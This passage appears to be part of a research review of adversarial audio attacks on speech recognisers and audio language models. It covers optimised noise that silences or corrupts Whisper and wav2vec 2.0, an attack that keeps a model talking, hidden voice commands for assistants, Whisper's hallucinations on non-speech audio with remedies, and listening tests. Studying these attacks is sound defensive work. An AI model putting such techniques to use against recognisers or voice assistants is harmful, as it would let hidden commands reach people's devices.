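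They repeated the louder test over the air with 25 recordings of speech. Average perplexity was about 1 with no added noise, 3 with random noise and 14 with optimised noise. The optimised noise therefore still had a larger effect than random noise when played through a loudspeaker, although some of the speech remained recognisable in the transcripts.

Liu and colleagues used the same idea with a short sound placed before the speech, which raised the word error rate to about 100 per cent on all six versions of Whisper. An empty transcript would also score 100 per cent, so the error rate alone doesn't show whether Whisper wrote nonsense or nothing.

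### Predicting speech in order to disrupt it

Noise made in advance can't be tailored to the words a person is about to say, but noise that is tailored to them usually comes too late. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this with a language model. Its system transcribes the first one to four seconds of an utterance, and Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, predicts the words likely to follow. A smaller network then combines the sound, the transcript and the prediction to produce three seconds of noise with one hundredth of the speech's power.

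The target was wav2vec 2.0, which normally gets about 2 per cent of words wrong on the test recordings. The noise raised the error rate to 35.6 per cent after one second of listening. White noise of the same strength changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points.

That headline figure assumes that the noise begins the instant the listening stops. By the researchers' own measurements, the system needs 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. They also tested delays of half a second and one second, which are more realistic, and word errors then ranged from 11.3 to 21.2 per cent. Averaging their results over the four listening times shows how much of the benefit the delay removes:

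| Noise based on | Word errors with no delay | Word errors with a delay of 0.5 or 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, transcript and predicted words | 27.9% | 18.1% |
| Sound only, same network | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Nothing: one fixed noise for all speech | 13.8% | 13.1% |

With a realistic delay, the full system outperforms a fixed noise by five percentage points. An attacker might reasonably prefer the fixed noise, which needs no microphone or language model.

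The reason for the advantage is also uncertain. When Xie and colleagues replaced the predicted words with the recogniser's transcript of what the person went on to say, the best result fell from 35.6 to 23.5 per cent. It should have risen if the attack succeeded because of foresight. They conclude that having text as an input helps even when the text is wrong. Differences between training runs could be another reason, since the results vary rather erratically. After three seconds of listening, for example, word errors drop from 21.2 per cent with a half-second delay to 11.3 per cent with a full second.

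All these tests used audio files. The program also scaled the noise to the loudness of the speech. A live attacker would not yet have heard that speech, so they would have to guess the right volume.

### Models the attacker can't inspect

Every attack so far in this section began with full access to at least part of the model. If the model is secret, the attacker has to optimise the sound on a different model and hope it also works on the secret one.

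The silencing noises did not transfer between model sizes. Raina and colleagues took the noises made for the smallest and the medium multilingual versions of Whisper and tried each on the three other sizes. The success rate was zero for all six combinations, even though OpenAI trained these models in much the same way. Optimising one noise on several models at once helped only partly. One made on all four English-only sizes silenced two of them over 95 per cent of the time but never silenced the other two.

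They attribute this to the marker having no pronunciation. Words such as "boy" have a sound, so different models should place their vectors in similar positions relative to other words. Training doesn't tie the end-of-text marker to any sound, so each model may place it somewhere different. To test this, they measured how far the marker's position shifts between two models and compared that with the average shift for ordinary words. They expected a transferable noise to exist if the marker's shift was no more than two standard deviations above that average.

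Their own results fit this explanation only loosely. Four of the six pairs of multilingual models pass the test, including the small and medium versions, but no noise transferred between those models either. A transferable noise may exist for them that this kind of search didn't find. If the explanation is right, sounds aimed at real words should also transfer better than silencing noises. Liu and colleagues could have checked this with their 13 recognisers, but they made a separate sound for each and list transfer to commercial systems as future work.

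Noise meant only to cause errors has worked better. The noise that Xie and colleagues made for wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a similar recogniser, to as much as 19 per cent, but it had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper. Whisper takes a mel spectrum as input, while the other two take the raw waveform. Whisper's decoder can also use the surrounding words to repair a damaged stretch.

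*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) altered the features of speech and rebuilt the sound from them, using only the small version of Whisper to guide the changes. People could still understand the altered speech, but it caused errors in larger and smaller versions of Whisper, and in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, on which most earlier attacks had little effect. Changes to the features may transfer to other models better than changes to individual samples because they affect something that all recognisers need.

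Audio language models seem to share some weaknesses too. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) describes an attack that keeps a model talking long after it should have finished. It worked 81 to 87 per cent of the time on the model used to optimise the sound, and 7 to 13 per cent on others.

| Attack | Made on | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing (Raina and colleagues) | One size of Whisper | Other sizes | 0% success |
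| Endless output (*Never Stop Speaking*) | One audio language model | Two others | 7–13% success |
| Word errors (Xie and colleagues) | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Up to 19% errors, from about 2% |
| Word errors (Xie and colleagues) | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Within about 1.5 points of the normal 4% |

Noise optimised against a public model also spoils the transcripts of private versions of that model. Nafez and colleagues found that this weakness persisted after further training on as much as 1,000 hours of additional speech. The noise they added was at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech.

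*DUAP* (2026) had the same limited aim. It used a small version of Whisper to optimise a single noise for all speech, then tested the noise on commercial recognisers from three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and iFlytek. It counted an attack as successful if at least half the characters in the transcript were wrong, even if the transcript contained no words chosen by the attacker.

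## What ordinary noise does to a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser can return words for a sound that nobody designed to fool it. Whisper does this for engines, barking dogs and silence. Researchers therefore need to know how often ordinary noise produces text, and which text it produces, before they can attribute a result to an attacker's design.

### Three hundred thousand clips without speech

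Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 audio files without speech. About 253,000 came from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, and 29,000 from FSD50K, a collection of labelled sound events. Another 8,700 were street noises from UrbanSound8K, and 931 came from MUSAN, a set of noises for speech research. They removed every file whose labels suggested a voice, and all music, because the labels did not reliably separate songs from instrumentals. They also added 9,301 files of silence and of artificial noise at various volumes.

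Whisper returned letters or numbers for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3 per cent. Outputs containing only punctuation did not count.

To test the effect of length, the researchers took 200 files and cut or joined them to fixed durations:

| Length | Clips that produced text | Share of that text among the 30 commonest outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% | 84.2% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% | 47.1% |
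| 20 seconds | 27.4% | 47.5% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% | 84.6% |

The same sound often produced different words at different lengths, so the character of the sound alone does not determine the text.

The low rate at 10 seconds is uncertain, because in another of their tests Whisper returned text for about 41 per cent of 8,272 AudioSet clips, all 10 seconds long. The 200 files were also unusual, since 70.5 per cent of them produced text at their original length. How the files were chosen, cut and joined may have affected the rates as much as length did.

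The type of sound mattered less. Rates ranged from 31.4 per cent for background sounds to 48.9 per cent for sounds with no obvious source. Animal noises, at 40.2 per cent, were close to the average, but a fifth of their transcripts repeated the same text over and over, about twice the usual share. Some of these transcripts were words such as "woof", which arguably describe the sound accurately.

### Why published rates differ so much

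Other researchers report much higher rates for the same model, partly because they count different things. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested 42 clips of room tone, the faint hiss of a quiet room. Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9 per cent of the clips and at least a full stop for all of them. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output.

Whisper's own check for missing speech makes an even larger difference. It discards a transcript if the no-speech marker is probable enough. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) counted only text that passed this check.

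| Test of Whisper large-v3 | Sounds | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | UrbanSound8K | Any output | 99.97% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | UrbanSound8K | Any output that passed the check | 76.08% |
| Zolkepli | Part of FSD50K | Words | 89.9% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Part of FSD50K | Any output that passed the check | 21.35% |
| Barański and colleagues | Mixed | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |

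Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give the same 21.35 per cent for a smaller version of Whisper, so one of the figures may be a copying error. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a program for running models at scale, does not offer Whisper's check. Companies that use vLLM may therefore see rates nearer the top of this range.

### "Thanks for watching"

In the large test by Barański and colleagues, the ten most common outputs accounted for just over half of the transcripts. "Thank you" made up 24.8 per cent and "thanks for watching" 10.3 per cent. Nearly 40,000 texts appeared only once each.

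"Subtitles by the amara org community" appears further down the list. It is a credit from a website where volunteers subtitle videos. People rarely say such a line aloud. It appears on screen, often at the end of a video, while music plays or nobody is talking. A model trained on captions like these learns to output the line for sound without speech. Barański and colleagues also conclude that Whisper's training on video transcripts explains much of the list.

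The phrases vary by language. Zolkepli merged four public collections into a list of 40,891 texts in 100 languages. The list includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

The classic formula P(X | W) × P(W) helps to explain why a model defaults to such phrases. If the sound X is noise, P(X | W) is low for every sentence W and differs little between sentences, so the language model's estimate P(W) determines the result. Whisper does not calculate the two terms separately, but its decoder behaves similarly when the sound provides little evidence. It favours words that captions tend to contain when nobody is speaking, which need not be the most common words in English.

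### Pauses in real conversations

Recordings of conversation also contain stretches without speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people retelling fairy tales, describing pictures and talking about their lives. Two-fifths came from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers ran the recordings twice in spring 2023 and looked for added text that changed between the runs. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added a recipe step about softened butter in one run and a different step about egg wash in the other. Checks by hand confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because the method missed invented text that was the same in both runs. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38 per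 cent contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address.

Invented text appeared in 1.7 per cent of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of the recordings of people without it. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses caused the difference, since the first group's recordings were 41 per cent non-vocal and the second group's 15 per cent. Their statistical model supports this, but the effect is modest, with ten percentage points more non-vocal time raising the estimated odds of invented text by about 10 per cent.

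Barański and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they added the pauses themselves. They took 80 spoken recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and put other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They detected loops or stock phrases in 0.3 per cent of the transcripts with one-second sounds, 11.9 per cent with 10-second sounds and 44.5 per cent with 30-second sounds. Pure silence did almost as much damage as noise. Part of the increase may occur because Whisper handles audio in 30-second windows and needs extra steps for anything longer.

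When Koenecke and colleagues repeated their test in December 2023, Whisper still produced invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. They found no comparable inventions when recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies transcribed the same recordings, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That was a weak test, because they had picked the recordings on which Whisper failed, and other recognisers may fail on different ones.

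Later results contradict the conclusion. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested newer recognisers on a selected set of noises. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each returned text for 25.2 per cent of the files, FunASR for 29.3 per cent, and a further-trained version of Qwen2-Audio for 35.5 per cent. A recogniser without a text-generating decoder does better. Wang and colleagues tested one that uses CTC, the frame-by-frame method of DeepSpeech, and it still returned text for 13.52 per cent of the UrbanSound8K clips.

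### Which parts of Whisper produce the text

Wang and colleagues searched Whisper's decoder for the source of the problem. Each of its layers has 20 self-attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text written so far. The researchers switched off one numbered head at a time and ran the street noises again. Without head 1, the share of clips that produced text fell by more than 30 percentage points. Without heads 1, 6 and 11, it fell from 99.97 to 24.10 per cent. The word error rate on clear audiobook speech rose only from 2.12 to 3.57 per cent, so these heads contribute much more to text from noise than to ordinary transcription.

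The fault is less concentrated than "three of 20 heads" suggests. The large-v3 decoder has 32 layers, and the researchers apparently switched off the heads with the same three numbers in every layer, or 96 heads out of 640. Heads that share a number need not have related functions. Wang and colleagues also describe 12 of the 20 heads as robust to noise, because switching off any one of them raised the rate. But the rate was already 99.97 per cent, which left only three clips that could raise it.

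They then retrained the three sets of heads on 105 hours of noise and music paired with empty transcripts. This cut the rate to 15.51 per cent and left word errors at 2.19 per cent. Retraining the whole decoder the same way nearly eliminated text from noise but raised word errors on speech to 100 per cent.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala change what happens inside the decoder without retraining it. First they collect the vectors that one decoder layer produces for two groups of noises, those that lead to text and those that Whisper correctly rejects. They pair the vectors and subtract one group from the other. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the few directions B along which these differences are largest. While Whisper runs, the program removes the part of each vector h that lies along those directions:

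h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

α sets how much of the part of h along B to remove. If h is (3, 4), B is the single direction (1, 0) and α is 1, then h′ is (0, 4). For large-v3, they removed four directions out of 1,280.

The projection makes the no-speech marker more probable for noise, so Whisper's own check rejects more of it. Across three sizes of Whisper and three collections of sounds, the average rate fell from 31.31 to 2.44 per cent, but large-v3 also rejected 10 to 12 per cent of real speech recordings. A gated version applies the projection only if a first pass suggests that speech may be missing. Its average rate was 3.74 per cent, and large-v3 rejected 1.4 to 2.9 per cent of those recordings.

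It is also possible to intervene in the encoder. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the encoder's vectors already carry information about whether a noise will lead to text, especially in the deeper layers. Adjusting those vectors cut large-v3's hallucination rate from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent. The decoder therefore seems to receive much of the information it would need to return nothing, but to use it poorly.

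### Removing the noise first

A simpler remedy is to keep the noise from reaching Whisper. Barański and colleagues compared several remedies on speech mixed with sounds they had not used before. The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent here because every invented word counts as an error.

| Remedy | Word errors |
|---|---|
| None | 104.8% |
| WebRTC, a voice activity detector | 68.3% |
| Removing loops and stock phrases from the transcript | 17.1% |
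| Silero, another voice activity detector | 8.0% |
| Silero, then removing loops and stock phrases | 6.5% |

The choice of detector matters a great deal. The phrase filter is also limited, because it has to keep "thank you" in case somebody really said it.

Detectors do less well on some other sounds. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a later version of Silero classified only 61 per cent of clips correctly in ESC-50, a collection of everyday noises. Even so, a detector looks like a better choice than the projection method unless running a second model is impractical. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's own comparison on large-v3, a detector reduced text from noise to 5.24 per cent on average, against 4.09 per cent for the gated projection. But with the detector, Whisper had a word error rate of 2.67 per cent on clear speech and rejected none of it, whereas with the projection it had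 an error rate of 6.17 per cent and rejected 2.86 per cent of the speech.

Retraining on noise alone can make a model write less in general. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training included such noise. It wrote words for only 9.3 per cent of non-speech sounds, but it recovered 41.1 per cent of spoken stock phrases, compared with 69.8 per cent for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore retrained large-v3 on both noise with empty transcripts and synthetic speech containing the stock phrases. The best version wrote words for 2.4 per cent of the room-tone clips, down from 61.9, and recovered 82.7 per cent of the spoken phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8 per cent of a harder set of real recordings without voices, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5 to 39.8 per cent.

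### Assistants that wake by mistake

Ordinary noise rarely triggers a voice assistant's wake-word detection. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof room and played them television, news and recorded speech. Light sensors recorded each activation, and the researchers replayed the sound ten times to confirm that it had triggered the speaker.

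Researchers found hundreds of sounds that accidentally triggered smart speakers, and all but two were speech. "A lesson" woke Alexa and "a city" woke Siri. The two exceptions were a ringing phone, which one speaker misrecognised as "Amazon", and a car horn, which another misrecognised as "Alexa". About six hours of environmental noise from the MUSAN corpus woke none of the speakers. Six hours is short, but 120 hours of television produced 217 triggers across the seven English wake words, which is about 11 every six hours.

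After a device accepts a wake word, the maker's servers check it again. For most wake words, this second check also accepted about half of the accidental triggers, though Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of television to smart speakers in the United States and Britain. Their headline figure of 0.95 false activations an hour comes from one device during the show that triggered it most often. Over two American rounds of the 134 hours, the worst device had 54 distinct false activations, or about one for every five hours played. Most false activations did not recur reliably when the researchers replayed the scene. The causes they could identify were similar-sounding words, unclear or foreign speech, and singing. They left non-verbal noises for future work.

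Designed triggers can also sound like speech. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* describes a computer search for fake wake words. The best ones woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time, but they sounded so similar to the real wake words that people might confuse them too. These results therefore don't show that static can wake a smart speaker.

Accidental waking remains a problem for developers. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) uses a test set of 3,667 labelled interactions with a commercial assistant, of which 1,309 were unintentional. The proportion in a test set is weak evidence of how often assistants wake by mistake at home.

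### Random noise as a baseline

Ordinary noise produces text that the model already favours, whereas a targeted attack has to produce text that the attacker chose. Sometimes these are the same text. In the test by Barański and colleagues, about 40 per cent of the clips produced text and about a quarter of that text was "thank you", so roughly one clip in ten produced "thank you" by chance. Noise optimised to make Whisper write "thank you" would therefore be very weak evidence that an attack works, and counting any output as a success would be weaker evidence still.

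Every attack study therefore needs a baseline of unoptimised noise. Some studies include one, and it can change how their results are interpreted. In the attack on Qwen2-Audio's encoder, random noise never produced the target sentences, which is strong evidence that the optimisation worked. In the quieter test of noise meant only to spoil recognition, random noise caused most of the same errors as the optimised noise.

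The baseline has to match the attack in length, loudness, recogniser settings and the rule for success. The rate at which Whisper produces text from noise ranges from about 12 to nearly 100 per cent depending on such choices. If an attacker makes 50 noises and reports the best, the baseline should also use the best of 50 random noises. If each random noise had a one-in-ten chance of producing "thank you", at least one of the 50 would almost certainly do so.

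White noise may be too weak a control, because optimised noise can have unusual features that disturb a recogniser. A stricter control is noise optimised for a different sentence. If that noise produces the target sentence as often as the noise optimised for it, the attacker has not controlled which words the recogniser outputs.

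## Listening tests: can people hear the words?

Researchers call these sounds "unintelligible", "meaningless" or "noise", but these terms don't distinguish between four cases. Listeners may not notice the sound at all, notice it but not hear it as speech, hear a voice but not understand the message, or be unable to write down the words.

The last two are easy to confuse. Someone who writes "activate airplane functionality" for "turn on airplane mode" has understood the command but transcribed it badly. In Bispham and colleagues' test of nonsense syllables, one listener transcribed a command well without recognising it, writing "pern pon clight" for a clip that apparently ran "purn hon klight".

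An attacker mainly needs people not to understand the command. Going unnoticed would be better still, but the obfuscated commands that Carlini and colleagues played to phones were far louder than conversation, so anyone in the room would have noticed them. None of the tests below measured whether people would notice a command unprompted, because the researchers always asked them to listen.

### Writing down the words

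Carlini and colleagues ran their listening tests on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They told the workers that the recordings contained human speech, possibly altered, and asked for a best guess. Workers earned $1.80 for a set of recordings, plus 20 cents for each correct transcription, and could replay the recordings as often as they liked. These conditions favoured the listeners, since a phone's owner would probably hear the command once, without warning. No worker heard both the normal and the obfuscated version of a command.

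Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcription had the right meaning, without knowing which version the worker had heard. They also counted how many transcriptions got at least half of the phonemes right.

| Command | Normal version understood | Obfuscated version understood | Obfuscated version, half the phonemes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 356 of 400 (89%) | 86 of 376 (23%) | 23 of 94 (24%) |
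| "Turn on airplane mode" | 315 of 456 (69%) | 109 of 444 (25%) | 52 of 111 (47%) |
| "Call 911" | 283 of 324 (87%) | 246 of 260 (95%) | 62 of 65 (95%) |
| All three | 954 of 1,180 (81%) | 441 of 1,080 (41%) | 137 of 270 (51%) |

(Carlini and colleagues round down, so they give 22, 24 and 94 per cent for the obfuscated commands.)

The overall figure of 41 per cent doesn't describe any of the three commands, and without "call 911" it would be 24 per cent. The totals for understanding are exactly four times the totals for phonemes, so they probably count each transcription four times, once for each judge. The result for the obfuscated "OK Google" would then come from only 94 transcriptions, which is still plenty to establish a fall from 89 to 23 per cent.

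The optimised commands for Sphinx were much harder to understand. Workers got the right meaning in 230 of 310 transcriptions of natural speech, but in only 1 of 377 transcriptions of the optimised commands. Three-quarters of the 377 had no words in common with the command, though 37, or 10 per cent, had at least half of the phonemes right.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether people took these commands for speech by placing one between two ordinary spoken phrases. Workers transcribed the spoken phrases with 80 per cent accuracy, but only 24 per cent of them tried to transcribe the command. The researchers concluded that most workers believed it was not speech. Some workers may instead have heard something like a voice but left it out because they couldn't understand it. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the workers what they thought the sound was.

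Bispham and colleagues asked about meaning directly. They recruited 20 native English speakers online and got usable answers from 17. Each person heard 12 nonsense clips that had worked on Google Assistant, mixed with two clear greetings, and said whether each clip had a meaning and what it was. All 17 got the greetings right. Three heard "turn on light" in one of the nonsense clips, but nobody recognised any other command or the wake word. (Bispham and colleagues later write that no listener heard a command, which contradicts this result.)

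Eight of the 17 listeners found no meaning in any of the nonsense. Most of the others sometimes matched the syllables to real words, as Google Assistant does, and heard phrases such as "hands off the yacht" and "smoking cause pain". Seventeen listeners are too few to establish that a clip is safe from detection, because even if one person in six could understand it, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none of the 17 did.

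Abdullah and colleagues did not run a listening test, arguing that a small study would amount to "merely reporting anecdotes". They also criticised the tests on Mechanical Turk because nobody could control the workers' age, first language, hearing, equipment or surroundings. But those factors would have affected the normal recordings too, and workers from the same website understood 89 per cent of the normal versions of "OK Google". Poor headphones therefore can't explain the drop to 23 per cent for the altered versions.

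To support their claim, they compared spectrograms of one command and found more high-frequency energy in their version than in the one by Carlini and colleagues. This is a reason to expect a harsher sound, but it is weaker evidence that people would be unable to understand the words.

### Choosing between two answers

Transcription is a demanding test, since a person may catch part of a message and still write nothing useful. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) used forced-choice tests, in which listeners pick one of two answers. They preregistered five experiments, fixing the designs, sample sizes and analyses in advance, and recruited 100 people for each on Mechanical Turk. On average, 77 per cent passed the checks on attention and sound quality. The results remained statistically significant when the researchers included those who failed.

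They made new clips with code from Carlini, using the full-access method for Sphinx because its commands had been the hardest to understand. They left out the corrections for playback through a loudspeaker.

| Experiment | Task | Correct | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose between a clip and the same clip reversed | 70.6% | 41% |
| 2 | Label a single clip as speech or not | 62.2% | 24% |
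| 3 | Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% | 35% |
| 4 | The same, with the options hidden until the clip ends | 67.8% | 36% |
| 5 | Choose the answer to a sum | 64.6% | 29% |

Guessing alone would give 50 per cent correct, so the last column applies a standard correction. If listeners know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, they get a share p = k + (1 − k)/2 right, so k = 2p − 1. This k is only a rough guide, because listeners also have hunches.

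The first experiment used 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". Lepori and Firestone told people that a robot had hidden English messages in some of the clips. Listeners played each clip forwards and backwards, as often as they liked, and chose the version they thought contained English. About 93 per cent of them were right more often than wrong, and 51 of the 54 clips drew more right answers than wrong ones. However, these results cover only the 56 of 100 people who passed the attention checks. In a repeat with clearer reminders, 73 people passed, and accuracy fell to 63.8 per cent.

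In the second experiment, people heard one clip at a time. They labelled 63.0 per cent of the forward clips as speech, but also 38.5 per cent of the reversed ones. Signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their willingness to say yes, makes it possible to compare this with the first experiment. In its simplest model, each clip gives an impression of being more or less like speech, and these impressions vary along a bell curve. The distance between the curves for forward and reversed clips, in standard deviations, is

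d′ = z(0.630) − z(0.385) ≈ 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, and Φ is the inverse of z. A listener who can compare two impressions should choose correctly with probability Φ(0.62/√2), or about 67 per cent, which lies between the results of the first experiment and its repeat. People were therefore about equally sensitive in both tests, and comparing two clips is easier than judging one.

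The first two experiments didn't test whether people understood anything. For the third, Lepori and Firestone took the 20 phrases that people had labelled most accurately in the second and removed the last word of each. After hearing "It is no use crying over spilled", for example, a listener might have to choose between "milk" and "medicine", and could choose correctly after catching only the word "crying". Because these were the easiest of the 54 phrases, the score is probably higher than it would be for a typical clip.

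The options might also have helped people hear the phrase when they replayed the clip. The fourth experiment therefore showed the options only after the clip had finished, and accuracy stayed the same. When people played a clip only once, they were right 69.8 per cent of the time, so they can't have needed the options to hear the words. That figure may be a little high, because people presumably replayed the clips they found hardest.

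The fifth experiment used sums such as "six minus two". Someone who caught only "minus" could beat chance by choosing the smaller answer. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked at the trials in which that strategy gives the wrong answer. People were right in 67.8 per cent of them, slightly more than overall, so some listeners must have understood whole sums. But what Lepori and Firestone call "complete (or nearly complete) comprehension" was not typical. After the correction for guessing, people knew the answer about three times in ten, even though they knew beforehand that the message would be two small numbers with a plus or a minus.

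### Would the owner of a phone notice?

Lepori and Firestone did not ask anyone to transcribe their clips. Their argument that people can pass these tests without being able to transcribe the sounds therefore depends on the earlier listeners, who heard different clips. They describe their procedure as running synthetic speech through a program that strips out features. This seems closer to the query-only method than to the attack on Sphinx, which needs no recording. If the procedure did differ, their clips may have been easier to understand than the ones that produced 1 success in 377. They do not report whether Sphinx recognised the new clips.

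The familiar phrases also helped listeners, because one or two words can identify a whole proverb. Lepori and Firestone reply that an attacker's commands would also be familiar, with predictable words such as "call", "browse" and "unlock". This is a good reply if the listener already suspects a command. But somebody cooking dinner has no reason to think that a hiss contains English, and isn't given two possible meanings to choose between.

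To explain why forced choice matters, Lepori and Firestone describe people with cortical blindness, who can't see because of brain damage. Some can't report what is in front of them but answer correctly when asked whether a line is horizontal or vertical. The comparison supports their point about perception but weakens their point about security, because knowledge that appears only when someone asks the right question won't make a person check their phone during an attack.

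The second experiment offers little support for their suggestion that people "may well know that they're being attacked". Even listeners who knew that half the clips contained English missed it in 37 per cent of those clips, and heard English in 38.5 per cent of the reversed ones.

Reversed speech is also an odd substitute for noise. According to Auditory Neuroscience's *Local time reversal and speech comprehension*, a web page with sound examples, speech played backwards still sounds like speech, somewhat like a foreign language. If the reversed clips kept some of this quality, listeners could reasonably label them as speech, but those answers were marked wrong. The first two experiments may therefore underestimate how often people hear a voice in these sounds.

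The listeners in each test had help that a victim would lack:

| Test | Property it measured | Help for the listener |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, scored for meaning | Understood | A warning that the sound was speech, replays, payment |
| Carlini and colleagues, scored by phonemes | Transcribable | The same |
| Carlini and colleagues, command between spoken phrases | Heard as speech, indirectly | A request to transcribe |
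| Bispham and colleagues | Understood | A request to look for meaning |
| Lepori and Firestone, experiments 1 and 2 | Heard as speech | A story about hidden English, replays |
| Lepori and Firestone, experiments 3 to 5 | Understood, at least in part | Two possible answers, replays |

Lepori and Firestone have good evidence that people hear more than noise in commands of this kind. Their results don't show that people would understand such a command unprompted, and the transcription tests are still better evidence on that question.

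### Why a clip becomes clear once its text is known

Psychologists use the word priming for the effect that leads Abdullah and colleagues to withhold the text of their samples.

In a 1981 study, Robert Remez and colleagues made sine-wave speech by replacing a spoken sentence with three pure tones that followed its formants, the resonances of the mouth and throat that distinguish one vowel from another. People who knew nothing about the recording mostly heard whistles or electronic sounds. When the researchers told others to expect a sentence, many could write it down. Someone who reads the sentence first usually hears it at once.

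A listener may know beforehand that a sound is speech, or even which words it contains. The workers who transcribed the obfuscated commands knew they were hearing speech, and so did everyone in the forced-choice experiments. A victim would know neither, which is another reason to think that the tests overstate what people would understand in practice.

Listeners who have just read the text expect to hear it, so they find even a poor match convincing. Their expectation biases them towards those words, roughly as a language model biases a speech recogniser towards likely words.

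Familiar words help in a similar way. *Perceptual restoration of locally time-reversed speech* compared real Japanese words with made-up ones in recordings cut into short pieces, each played backwards. With slow speech, listeners' sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.65 to 2.06 across six levels of distortion for real words, and from 1.56 to −0.47 for made-up words. Listeners therefore have a better chance of making out a distorted command if it uses everyday words.

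Carlini and colleagues misjudged how intelligible their "call 911" clip was, and they blamed priming. But priming should have made the clip seem clearer to them than to strangers, so perhaps they overcorrected for it. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the phrase is so common in the United States that American listeners were already primed to hear it. They recommend testing candidate clips on several rounds of outside listeners, which an attacker could also do.

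### Speech reversed in very short pieces

The shortest reversed pieces that worked over the air for Abdullah and colleagues lasted about 1 to 3.4 milliseconds. But most research on reversed speech is about much longer pieces.

Saberi and Perrott (1999), in *Cognitive restoration of reversed speech*, reported that people can still understand a sentence after it is cut into short pieces and each piece is reversed. According to Ueda and colleagues, they used a single sentence, with pieces of 20 to 300 milliseconds, and asked seven listeners to rate how intelligible it was. Steffen and Werani had tried something similar in 1994 with German nonsense sentences, leaving frequencies below 300 hertz untouched. They found that most people understood the sentences perfectly when the pieces were shorter than 40 milliseconds.

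The upper limit on the length of the reversed pieces varies between studies. In the recordings from Auditory Neuroscience, reversing speech in 20-millisecond pieces doesn't make it harder to understand. At 50 milliseconds some listeners catch an occasional word, and at 100 people normally understand nothing. Ueda and colleagues' listeners still identified more than half of the syllables at 50 milliseconds. Speaking speed probably explains part of the difference, because each piece contains more sounds when speech is fast. Ueda and colleagues also suspect that slow speech and subjective ratings affected Saberi and Perrott's results.

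Abdullah and colleagues' pieces are 6 to 20 times shorter than the shortest that Saberi and Perrott used. In *Re: Intelligibility of reversed speech, Why?*, a reply to a 2001 question on a mailing list about hearing, Hershey gives two reasons to doubt that shorter pieces are always easier to understand. Very short pieces can't preserve the formants, and the jumps between pieces add noise. The attack samples may therefore not be perfectly clear, even though their pieces are so short.

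A calculation with a single tone shows what happens to the formants. Reversing pieces of length T turns a tone of frequency f into a mixture of tones at f + n/T, where n is any whole number, positive or negative. (A frequency of −700 hertz sounds the same as 700.) Relative to the original tone, each new tone has the strength

|sin(πu) / (πu)|, where u = 2fT + n

With 1-millisecond pieces, a 300-hertz tone keeps only half its strength, and a stronger tone appears at 700 hertz, with 76 per cent of the original strength. Shifts of this size can move energy from one formant to another. With 20-millisecond pieces, the possible tones are only 50 hertz apart, so most of the energy stays near its original frequency. With pieces of an eighth of a millisecond, the shortest that Gotoh and colleagues tested, the 300-hertz tone keeps 99 per cent of its strength. Speech could therefore be clear with extremely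 short pieces and with 20-millisecond pieces, but much less clear in between.

Research on phase supports the same conclusion. *Further intelligibility results from human listening tests using the short-time phase spectrum* (Alsteris and Paliwal, 2006) found that phase contributes significantly to how well people understand speech in windows of 20 to 40 milliseconds. Kazama and colleagues reported in 2010 that phase also matters in windows shorter than 4 milliseconds, a range that includes all of the attack's shortest pieces. Reversal changes the phases, so it damages information that listeners use at that scale.

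Shuffling the samples within each piece also takes effect at this scale. Adolfi and colleagues found that their recognisers could no longer recognise the speech once the shuffled pieces reached about 2 milliseconds, and people show a similar decline. Shuffling does more damage than reversal because it also changes the magnitudes.

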